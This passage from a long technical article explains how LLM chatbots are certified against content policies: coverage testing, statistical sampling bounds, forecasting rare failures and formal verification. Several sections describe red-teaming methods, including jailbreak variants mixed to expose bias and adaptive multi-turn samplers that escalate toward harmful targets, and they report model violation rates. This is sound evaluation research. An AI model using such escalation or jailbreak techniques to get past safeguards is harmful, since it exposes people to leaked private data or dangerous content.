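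Earlier work on image classifiers had cast doubt on the idea. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that test sets built to raise neuron coverage found fewer defects and contained images that were less natural. Such findings led Wan and Wang to score test sets by the failures they expose. Stricter criteria count combinations of active neurons, but according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a 2025 survey, they can require a great deal of computing on large models. They would not solve the basic problem either. A line of code that has never run is worth running because it could contain a defect, but nobody knows what, if anything, an inactive neuron has to do with email addresses.

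### Covering topics and meanings

A content policy is about meaning, so it seems natural to measure coverage by meaning too. The simplest way is a taxonomy, a list of topics divided into subtopics. "Privacy" might contain "contact details", which contains "email addresses", "telephone numbers" and "home addresses". The assessor writes a fixed number of prompts for each subtopic, much as Ahmed and colleagues kept 20 for each policy statement. Such a list is easy to explain and shows if nobody has tested telephone numbers, but it leaves out any subtopic its author didn't think of.

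An assessor could instead let software find the groups. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The assessor could embed a month of the chatbot's traffic, sort it into 200 clusters and test prompts from each. This may turn up subjects that the taxonomy lacks, such as customers asking for the address of a delivery driver. But the clusters contain only what people asked that month, and prompts with similar meanings may not be equally safe. A request for Jane Doe's email address and a request for the same address with "at" and "dot" written out as words could easily land in the same cluster, even though the guard would block the response to the first and pass the response to the second.

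Adaptive random testing needs no groups at all. It relies on a measure of distance between prompts and proceeds as follows:

1. Run one test.
2. Draw several candidates at random from a large pool.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is greatest, and return to step 2.

The method assumes that failures occupy connected regions, so a prompt close to one that passed will probably pass too. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried it on 46 prompt templates with known correct answers, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They scored each way of ordering the tests from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared, with a random order scoring about 50.

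The distance that worked best comes from file compression. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of a text and *C*(*xy*) the compressed size of two texts joined together, the normalised compression distance is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}$$

For example, if two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 130 bytes together, their distance is 30/120, or 0.25. They have a lot in common, because the second one adds only 30 bytes.

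With the compression distance, the average score was about 7% better than with a random order. The embedding distance gave no statistically significant improvement across the 46 tasks. Results also varied widely between tasks. On a task about following directions, compression scored 83, while embeddings scored 49, the same as a random order. On a task about sorting descriptions into categories, embeddings scored 67 and compression 52. On one about the order of adjectives, embeddings scored 37, well below a random order. An assessor can't tell in advance which distance suits a policy, and the wrong one can do worse than a random order.

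Yoon and colleagues also found that some failures did cluster. In the sorting task, the model repeatedly mistook companies for buildings when their descriptions mentioned locations. They therefore tried a variant that measures distance only from tests that passed, so that the search does not avoid tests near a known failure. With the compression distance, this improved the score in 32 of the 46 tasks, though by less than 1% on average. The assumption behind the method is weaker for attacks. Tang and colleagues found with glitch tokens that exactly the same text can get different responses when it is encoded as different tokens, and no distance based on the visible text can distinguish these encodings.

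The choice of categories limits every version of coverage. Wan and Wang measured how much by keeping only three of their five image changes and three of their five text changes, and running every combination of those. For the Qwen models, they found on average about three-fifths of the affected questions, even though each reduced test set had 100% coverage within its own categories. The share also varied a good deal with which three changes they kept. An assessor of the chatbot has no complete set to compare with, and so can't calculate how much the chosen categories leave out.

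### What 100% coverage allows an assessor to claim

If the chatbot passes the array of 50 prompts, run 125 times, an honest certificate might read:

> For the 10 attributes and 50 values on the attached list, the test set contains every pair of values at least once. The judge found no violation in 6,250 responses, generated at temperature 1 between 5 and 7 October 2026.

That is a test result, and the first sentence only describes how the assessor chose the tests. The 50 prompts contain at most 40% of the combinations of three values and about one in 195,000 of the complete combinations. Each combination appears in one wording. The certificate could support a broader claim if somebody proved that all prompts with the same attributes produce the same result, as a tester can for differences in capitalisation that the software removes. Nobody has proved this for differences in tone or pretext.

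Full coverage doesn't support a claim about the violation rate either. The array includes rare and common values about equally often, while real users might write in English nine times out of ten and hardly ever claim to be police officers. To estimate the rate, an assessor has to draw prompts at random from a stated source.

Coverage remains useful for finding gaps. A table of attribute pairs can show that nobody has tested Portuguese requests that follow a long conversation, a gap that would be hard to spot in a list of 10,000 prompts. This also works for test sets assembled by hand, because a program can count the pairs they contain. The count is more informative if the attributes come from past failures than if the assessor invents them.

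Past failures also help an assessor decide which tests to run first. Wan and Wang ranked their 400 combinations by how often other models had failed them, then used that order to test a new model on new images. For the Qwen models, the first ten tests found about 70% of the affected questions and the first 25 found 80%. When the strongest changes came first, ten tests found only about 30%. A developer that has already tested several versions of a chatbot can use such a ranking with almost no extra work. Building one from scratch would have taken between 327,000 and 420,000 runs of the other models in their experiment. Zhou and colleagues ranked tests by neuron coverage, giving priority to any that raised it by more than a typical paraphrase did. On three models, this rule correctly distinguished attacks from paraphrases in 84% to 91% of cases, though it needs access to the model's activations.

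Finally, a structured test set is good at catching regressions, failures that a new version introduces. The developer runs the same prompts on the old and new versions and looks at the combinations whose verdict has changed. Each prompt needs more than one run. When Wan and Wang reran the failures of two unchanged models, about 10% passed the second time, even though the software always chose the most likely token. A developer who reran each failing prompt once after an update could therefore record about one in ten as fixed even if the update had fixed none of them.

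## Certifying a violation rate by sampling

Results from randomly chosen test prompts support a claim about prompts nobody tested. Random sampling is therefore the natural way to support a distributional claim, such as that fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses to last month's traffic contain a private address.

### The procedure

1. Fix the distribution. For the chatbot, this could be an equal chance of drawing any of the million prompts in September's log, each with its earlier conversation.
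2. Fix the configuration, the judge, the number of tests *n* and the confidence level before seeing any results.
3. Draw *n* prompts independently and generate one new response to each.
4. Judge the responses and count the violations, *x*.
5. Compute an upper limit on the violation rate from *n* and *x*.

One response per prompt is enough here, because the violation rate averages over both the choice of prompt and the model's random choices. A prompt that produces a violation once in 85 attempts adds an average of 1/85 of a violation to the count each time it is sampled.

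For the last step, statisticians commonly use a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The 95% upper limit *p̄* is the solution of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k}=0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *x* violations or fewer if the true rate is *p̄*. At any higher rate, so few violations would be even less likely. If 3 of 10,000 responses violate the rule, the observed rate is 0.03% and the upper limit is 0.078%. An assessor who also wants a lower limit splits the permitted 5% error equally between the two limits, which gives an interval from 0.006% to 0.088%. These figures assume a perfect judge. If people confirm every flag but the judge misses a fifth of the violations, the assessor has to divide the upper limit by 0.8.

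A 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true violation rate is, the computed upper limit falls below it in at most 5% of repetitions. More than 5% of issued certificates can still be false. If 1,000 companies submitted chatbots with violation rates just above the permitted one, about 50 would pass, and all 50 certificates would be false.

### When no test fails

If no response violates the rule, only the first term of the sum remains, and the equation is easy to solve:

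$$(1-\bar p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a two-sided interval, the 3 becomes 3.7. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version to study the probability of a harmful response to a single fixed prompt. In one experiment, the researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed 1,000 generated tokens in total. Sampling produced only a dozen responses, none of them harmful, so the upper limit on the probability was still about 26%.

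*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that deployed models receive billions of queries a day. The table converts violation rates into expected daily violations, assuming one billion queries a day. It also assumes that testing costs one cent per prompt.

| Rate to certify | Clean tests needed | Cost of testing | Expected violations a day at that rate |
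|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | 1 |

At a billion responses a day, a violation rate of one in a million allows a thousand violations a day. To certify with 95% confidence that the expected number is below one a day, an assessor needs a sample of about three days' worth of traffic with no violations, whatever the daily volume.

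One violation raises the requirement from 3 million tests to 4.7 million, and three violations raise it to 7.8 million. To have a good chance of passing, the chatbot needs a true violation rate well below the certified rate. With a true rate of 1 in 10 million, it completes 3 million tests without a violation only 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, its true rate must be about 1 in 58 million.

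### Rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 made this arithmetic famous among engineers of safety-critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight-control systems, for which a common target was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to support that figure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would reduce this to about 340 years.

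Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an engineer begins with no reason to prefer one failure rate over another, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *s* hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

So a system that has run cleanly for a year has an even chance of running cleanly for another year. By the same formula, a chatbot that has passed 3 million tests has an even chance of producing 3 million more clean responses, which takes a little over four minutes at a billion responses a day. Its chance of getting through a day without a violation is 0.3%. The engineer could justify more optimism with other evidence, such as a proof about the design, but not with the test record alone.

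The argument has less force for language models than for aircraft, because tests are cheap and machines can run them in parallel, so three million tests are affordable. A shortage of prompts is likely to be the bigger problem. If a chatbot receives a million prompts a month, collecting 3 million independent real prompts takes three months, and collecting 3 billion takes 250 years. The assessor can sample the same log entries repeatedly, but the certificate then covers only that log, not the prompts customers will send in the future.

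Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards to get their combined rate. Suppose the model leaks an address in 1 response out of 1,000 and the guard misses 1 in 1,000 of a collection of leaked addresses. If these failures were independent, the chatbot would leak once in a million responses. But if a tenth of the model's leaks are spelled-out addresses, and the guard misses all of those, the true rate is at least 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can establish independence by experiment at such low rates, since that would take as many tests as measuring the combined rate directly. The assessor may as well test the model and guard together.

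### Certificates that researchers have issued

Researchers have used Clopper-Pearson intervals to certify several kinds of behaviour, mostly at rates far above one in a million. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats people differently according to a demographic group named in the prompt. They took 250 unfinished sentences about professions and made two prompts from each, one about a man and one about a woman. They put the same random prefix before both prompts and used a bias detector to compare the two responses.

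They drew the prefixes from three distributions. The first consisted of random tokens. The second consisted of variants of a popular jailbreak (a text meant to bypass a model's safety training), made by mixing in instructions from other jailbreaks and replacing a few tokens at random. The third added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the popular jailbreak, which requires access to the model's internals. Each certificate used 50 draws and gave a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased pair of responses. The table shows averages over the 250 sentences for five of the nine models.

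| Model | Unbiased with no prefix | Certified range, random tokens | Certified range, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

All five models look almost perfect without a prefix, but their results differ sharply with the mixed jailbreaks. GPT-4 also gave unbiased responses 99.9% of the time when the main jailbreak was used unaltered, so testing only that text would have missed the weakness that its variations exposed.

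The good scores are harder to interpret. If all 50 draws are clean, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or 93%, so no model could have scored higher. Claude's results are about as good as this design allows, but they don't rule out a bias rate of one pair in 15. Each interval has a 5% chance of error, so about a dozen of a model's 250 intervals could be wrong. The averages have no stated confidence level. The bias detector agreed with people in 76% of cases, so the limits are more reliable for the detector's verdicts than for bias itself.

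The same method can certify a model's rate of correct answers. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, generated questions from databases of linked facts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. A program picked a chain of facts at random, turned it into a question and supplied the passages needed to answer it. In a harder version, it also shuffled the passages and added a distracting one. With 250 draws per certificate, the certified range for Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of correct answers on general knowledge averaged 80–89% in the plain version and 64–75% in the harder one.

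The researchers conclude that fixed test sets inflate scores, but their evidence is mixed. Gemini scored 87% on a fixed set of plain questions, which is within its certified range for plain questions and above only its range for harder ones. The fixed set had no distracting passages, so the gap mostly shows that scores on easy questions are a poor guide to scores on difficult ones. Random sampling would not have helped if the researchers had sampled only easy questions.

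For conversations, the assessor has to choose what counts as one draw. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, treat a whole conversation as a draw and bound the probability that at least one of its responses reveals a specified harmful target. They start with a set of queries and link those with similar meanings. A sampler then picks a sequence of queries in one of several ways:

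- It picks each query at random from those it has not yet used.
- It follows links, so that each query leads naturally to the next. In one variant, the last query must come from a set close to the harmful target.
- It adapts to the model. If the model answers, the sampler favours a linked query closer to the target, and if the model refuses, it favours a milder one.

The sampler can also put a jailbreak before a query. The turns within a conversation depend heavily on each other, especially with the adaptive sampler, but the interval is still valid because it only requires separate conversations to be independent.

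One hundred queries can form up to 10 billion five-turn sequences if queries can repeat, while a typical fixed test set might contain 20. The researchers found Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier the safest of the models they tested, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 the riskiest. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, a summary for general readers by the team's Amazon members, reports that the worst result was a lower limit of over 70%, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime. The researchers used a ChatGPT-based judge to classify responses as harmful or not. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, but anyone who can send prompts to a newer model can repeat the method.

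Sampling whole conversations also avoids the weaker guarantee that comes from certifying one turn at a time. If each response is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before it, multiplying these bounds guarantees only that a 20-turn conversation is safe with probability at least 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) describes this exponential decline and tries to slow it by using regularities in how conversations develop.

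In each of these studies, the certificate covers a distribution that the researchers wrote themselves. *Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions, including ones over conversations. If the distribution is published as a program, an outsider can draw a new sample from it and check the certificate. Wadhwa and colleagues used the same kind of interval for their Enron result, but for each prompt they computed limits on the probability of a leak instead of judging one response.

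### Estimating what the sample did not contain

An assessor with 1,000 tests may want to know what will happen in 100,000 uses. Jones and colleagues try to forecast this from how close the test prompts came to failing. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The prompt about Jane Doe has an elicitation probability of about 0.012, even if its one test response was a refusal.

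The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Results from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, suggest that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten scores and extend the line to prompts rarer than any in the test.

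Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts leaks an address once in 1,000 attempts and the tenth worst once in 10,000. Fitting the line to just these two points keeps the arithmetic simple. As powers of ten, the two probabilities have exponents of −3 and −4, so going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent by a quarter. Two more tenfold steps take it to −2.25 and then −1.69, which gives a forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will leak about once in 49 attempts. If the worst test prompt had leaked once in 2,000 attempts, the forecast would be once in 177.

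Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used two Claude models and the corresponding base models. In most experiments, they computed the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, because repeated sampling would rarely detect such small probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

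That is accurate enough to be useful for deciding what to investigate before a launch, but not for a certificate. A method that underestimates a third of the time cannot serve as a 95% upper limit, and the method provides no margin to correct for this. The straight line is an assumption about prompts nobody has seen, and a rare kind of prompt that the model handles differently could lie far from it.

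In work presented in 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a narrower problem involving rare behaviour. As Jones and colleagues describe it, they estimated how often a model's most likely next token is one particular token when prompts come from an artificial distribution. Importance sampling, which draws failure-prone prompts more often and then corrects the estimate for doing so, did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers.

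For example, suppose one prompt in a million comes from someone claiming to be a police officer, and the chatbot leaks an address in response to 10% of these prompts. They cause one leak per 10 million prompts overall, so plain sampling would hardly ever find one. The assessor instead draws from a distribution in which half the prompts make this claim. If 1,000 draws contain 500 such prompts, 50 of which cause leaks, each of these leaks gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002, because the assessor has made these prompts 500,000 times as common. The estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10 million, which matches the true rate of leaks from police claims.

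Suppose the chatbot also leaks once in 100,000 ordinary prompts for some unrelated reason. The sample's 500 ordinary prompts would almost certainly include no such leak, and the estimate would be about a hundred times too low. With no leaks in 500 tests, the upper limit for ordinary prompts can be set no lower than 0.6%, and reweighting the police claims cannot improve it. Nazeri and colleagues object more generally that neither Wu and Hilton's estimates nor those of Jones and colleagues come with a guarantee of correctness.

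In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict a lower limit on how many responses a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. They calibrate these predictions to hold at a chosen rate across a population of prompts, so some individual prompts will produce an unsafe response sooner than predicted. This statistical guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it avoids the straight-line assumption.

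### How a certificate can go wrong

The mathematics behind the Clopper-Pearson interval is secure, so a false certificate usually comes from a sample that doesn't meet its conditions.

The most common problem is probably that the test prompts differ in distribution from those in real use. If 1% of October's prompts are of a kind that September's log did not contain, October's violation rate could be 1% even if September's was zero. Three million tests on September's log without a violation would not reduce that figure. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from a trial with real users, which brings the distribution closer to actual use but does not account for later changes. The assessor can at least compare the new traffic with the old and withdraw the certificate if they differ too much.

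Dependence between tests is less obvious. An assessor might produce 10,000 prompts by choosing 200 templates at random and filling each with 50 customers' names. If the chatbot's response depends only on the template, the assessor has in effect run 200 tests. The upper limit after a clean run is then 1.5%, not 0.03%. The usual correction for grouped samples divides the number of tests by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

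where *m* is the size of each group and ρ the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 50, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 10,000 tests to the equivalent of about 1,700. A serving system that stores responses and reuses them for repeated prompts creates the same problem. Since the assessor rarely knows the correlation in advance, it is safer to draw a new template for every test.

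An assessor can also invalidate a certificate by stopping when the result looks good. Nazeri and colleagues show that the upper limit of a Clopper-Pearson interval falls during a run of harmless responses and jumps when a harmful one appears, so an assessor who watches it can stop while it is low. Restarting after a failure is worse. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a violation. If the company tries ten times and reports only the best run, the chance of reporting a pass rises to 40%.

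Trying several versions is legitimate if the calculation accounts for it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this when choosing among candidate prompts for a judge. It keeps the certification data separate from the data used to develop the candidates, and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among them. With 20 candidates, each is allowed an error of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6. Choosing freely among 20 system prompts therefore requires only twice as many tests, but the stated confidence is false if the 19 rejected prompts are left out of the calculation.

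Finally, the developer may have trained the model on the test prompts. Both papers by Chaudhary and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust public test sets, since developers train models on vast amounts of text that can include them. Drawing new prompts from a very large distribution makes exact repeats unlikely, but a developer could still train on other prompts generated by the same program. This could make the model much safer on that distribution than elsewhere. The certificate would still be true of the program's prompts, but it would be a poor guide to the model's behavior on other prompts. An assessor can reduce this risk by keeping the program secret until the test is over.

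### Attackers choose their prompts

A violation rate measures how often randomly drawn prompts produce a violation. It doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who searches for a prompt that works and then reuses it. Suppose exactly one of the 60,000 questions on the company's list always produces Jane Doe's address. An assessor who draws 3,000 questions at random has a 95% chance of missing it, and would then certify a rate below 1 in 1,000. The certificate would be correct, because the true rate is 1 in 60,000, but anyone who found that question could get the address every time.

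Amer and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on expected loss. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker obtains a forbidden response that the guard passes, and λ the smallest loss such a response causes. A successful attack occurs with probability ασ and costs at least λ. If no other use produces a negative loss, then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \;\ge\; \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

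This formula does not include the average error on ordinary traffic. Suppose the company has certified a rate of one in a million and receives a million prompts a month, so it expects at most one leak a month. If attackers then send 1 in 1,000 prompts and succeed half the time, they add 500 leaks a month. If each leak costs the company at least $200, the expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.5 × $200, or 10 cents per prompt, for a total of $100,000 a month.

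The formula gives a lower bound, so the real loss may be much higher. Amer and colleagues also stress that the three quantities are assumptions. The company can perhaps estimate α from its logs and λ from past incidents, but σ depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers are. If a guard blocks every forbidden response, σ is zero for every attacker, but a σ of zero for one attacker may only mean that this attacker was unskilled.

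Random tests are a poor way to find out what a skilled attacker can do. A search guided by earlier results can find failures that random tests miss, as Nazeri and colleagues did on prompts where plain sampling had found none. But the share of tests that fail in such a search does not estimate the violation rate for any natural source of prompts.

Sampling from a distribution of attacks, as Wang and colleagues did, is a partial answer. An attacker could run the same sampler, so a lower limit of 70% on the violation rate means that even an unskilled attacker can expect to succeed in at least 70% of conversations drawn that way. A low upper limit is much less informative, because an attacker could use a better method and succeed more often.

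## Formal verification of the model as it stands

Random sampling can miss a prompt that an attacker later finds. To rule such a prompt out, an assessor needs a sound bound, which is a limit computed from the model's weights that the true value provably never crosses. Researchers have worked separately on two kinds of sound bound. The first limits the network's output for every input in a set. The second limits the probability of a violation across all possible responses to a fixed prompt. The strongest certificate would cover every response to every prompt, so it would need to combine the two.

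### Bound propagation through a small network

Most verifiers for the first problem use bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, the range that each later number can take. A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the method:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2+0.3$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the network refuses a request whenever *y* is positive. For the original request, *x*₁ is 0.5 and *x*₂ is 0.2, which gives a score of 0.7. The assessor wants to prove that the network still refuses if each input changes by up to 0.3, so *x*₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and *x*₂ between −0.1 and 0.5.

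The simplest version passes intervals through the network. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 1.3, and so does *h*₁. The difference lies between −0.3 and 0.9, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.9. The score is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.5. The true minimum is 0.1. The calculated bound is too low to be useful because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 0.2, with the largest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 0.8.

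Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by keeping formulas instead of ranges. Since *x*₁ + *x*₂ is always positive here, *h*₁ equals it exactly. The other neuron bends at zero, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that never falls below it:

$$h_2 \le 0.75\,(x_1-x_2+0.3)\quad\Rightarrow\quad y \ge 0.25\,x_1+1.75\,x_2+0.075 \ge -0.05$$

This is much closer, but still below zero. Bound propagation can fail to prove a true claim, as it does here, though *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) stresses that the method never certifies a false one.

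Splitting the problem in two completes the proof. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the score is 2*x*₂ + 0.3, which is at least 0.1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.3, which is at least 0.4. The network therefore refuses every input in the set. Dijkstra's program fragment also needed two cases, but a network with 50 neurons that can each be on or off could need 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Practical tools split only where the bounds are too loose, but still often run out of time.

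### Why bounds loosen in a transformer

The limits for one layer are the starting point for the next, so any looseness compounds. If each block of a network made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, the twelve blocks of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, would together make them about 130 times too wide.

Attention adds its own difficulties. An attention head carries information between positions in the text. It computes a query at one position and scores each position it can read by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values at those positions.

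Suppose an attention head reads two positions that both have the value 10. The weights add up to 1, so the output is always 10. If each score can range from −1 to 1, each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately allows both to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, and concludes that the output lies between 2.4 and 17.6. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that avoids this error by carrying the constraint on the sum of the weights through the later calculations.

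Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traces the difficulty of verifying attention to the multiplication of queries and keys. Researchers often blame softmax instead, since its exponentials and divisions have no exact form in linear arithmetic. The exact worst case for a single head can be found efficiently if the query is fixed, or if each token can change only to others on a list. But if queries and keys can both vary over boxes of values, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so no known method solves every case quickly.

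Ataei also developed a tighter bound and tested it separately on every attention head of GPT-2 small. It improved on linear bound propagation for every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. However, the preprint does not bound the output of the whole model, where looseness would accumulate across layers.

Loose bounds are a problem for an assessor because a failed proof might mean either that the model is unsafe or that the method is weak. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* describes how to narrow this down by also attacking the model. If the verifier proves a claim for changes of up to 0.02 and an attack breaks it at 0.05, the true limit lies somewhere between. An attack that succeeded at 0.01 would mean the verifier has a bug.

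### A ball is not a set of paraphrases

A token enters a language model as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Verifiers usually let these numbers vary within a ball, which contains every list within some distance ε of the original. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) suggests that a proof for such a ball can relieve concern about synonym substitutions within it, which is true, although the ball may contain few synonyms or none.

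Almost every point in the ball is an input that nobody can type, since users can enter only tokens from the vocabulary. The proof must still cover these points, which makes it harder. The ball also leaves out most paraphrases. "How can I write to Jane Doe?" has a different structure from "What is Jane Doe's email address?", and even adding "Please" to the start of a question shifts every later token by one position. A larger ball would include more synonyms, but it could also include words with the opposite meaning, because words used in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

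*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports an experiment on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using three sets of five sentences built from actual paraphrases. These structured sets revealed differences between attention heads that balls around the embeddings did not. Anyone can test five sentences by running the model on each one, so the approach would be more useful where the choices multiply. For example, if each of ten words has five permitted alternatives, there are nearly ten million prompts.

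These proofs usually establish robustness, meaning the model's decision stays the same throughout the region. If the chatbot reveals Jane Doe's address when asked the original question, a proof of robustness shows only that it also reveals the address when asked similar questions. The assessor has to check the original response separately.

### How large a network researchers can verify

The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives a sense of the scale. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 benchmarks, including these:

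| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image |
| Image generators, some using transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Two image-classifying transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft collision detector | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

The table lists the network sizes that the competition attempted, but a tool may prove some properties of a network and run out of time on others. It also shows that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some properties of the largest network let only one pixel vary, while the transformers are tiny but have thousands of inputs that can vary. Their designers cut them to two or three layers, replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 1 part in 255. The two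 transformers classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

To discourage false proofs, the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with splitting into cases, as in the small example above.

Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, has about 500 times as many weights as VGGNet16 and more than 900,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers. Faster computers alone would not be enough to verify a model like this. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that existing verifiers relate one input to one fixed output, whereas a language model chooses tokens at random and uses each choice as input to the next step.

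### Proofs based on understanding the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short sequence, worked out how the trained weights did it, and used that explanation to shorten proofs of the models' accuracy.

A model that takes four numbers between 0 and 63 has 16.8 million possible input sequences, and running them all would be a valid proof. But if the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies what it reads, a program can check the worst case for each combination of largest number and nearest competitor, so that one check covers a whole group of sequences. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave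 tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that many small, unexplained irregularities in the weights added up in the worst-case calculation.

Also in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than testing every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Since 14,400 inputs are few enough to test directly, the work is valuable for its method. The two 2026 papers on certified interpretability and certified edits similarly aim to turn findings about a model's internal workings into guarantees for many inputs.

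The idea is attractive for content policies because one argument can cover many prompts. But the toy tasks have right answers that a short program can specify, and researchers understood nearly everything the networks did. Nobody has a comparable explanation of what determines whether a large model reveals an address. A guarantee of 95% accuracy would also allow violations on up to one prompt in twenty.

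### Bounding every response to one prompt

The second problem is easier in one respect, because an assessor can run the actual model on the actual prompt. BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, builds a tree of possible responses. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token with the probability that the model gives it. At any time, each tip of the tree is either a complete response that complies, a complete response that violates the rule, or unresolved. The researchers call the set of tips the frontier.

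BEAVER repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved tip. If the response there is complete, the judge labels it. If not, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and each token becomes a new tip. The table shows an invented case in which the chatbot answers a question about Jane Doe. For simplicity, each phrase counts as one token, and the table omits only branches with a probability of 0.04 or less.

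| Branch chosen | Probability | Result | Limits on the probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 1.00 | Model gives "Sorry." 0.70, "Her address is" 0.12, other tokens 0.18 | 0 to 1 |
| "Sorry." | 0.70 | Response ends 0.62, continues 0.08 | 0 to 1 |
| "Sorry.", complete | 0.62 | Judge finds compliance | 0.62 to 1 |
| "Her address is" | 0.12 | Jane's address 0.06, other tokens 0.06 | 0.62 to 1 |
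| "Her address is" and the address | 0.06 | Response ends 0.05, continues 0.01 | 0.62 to 1 |
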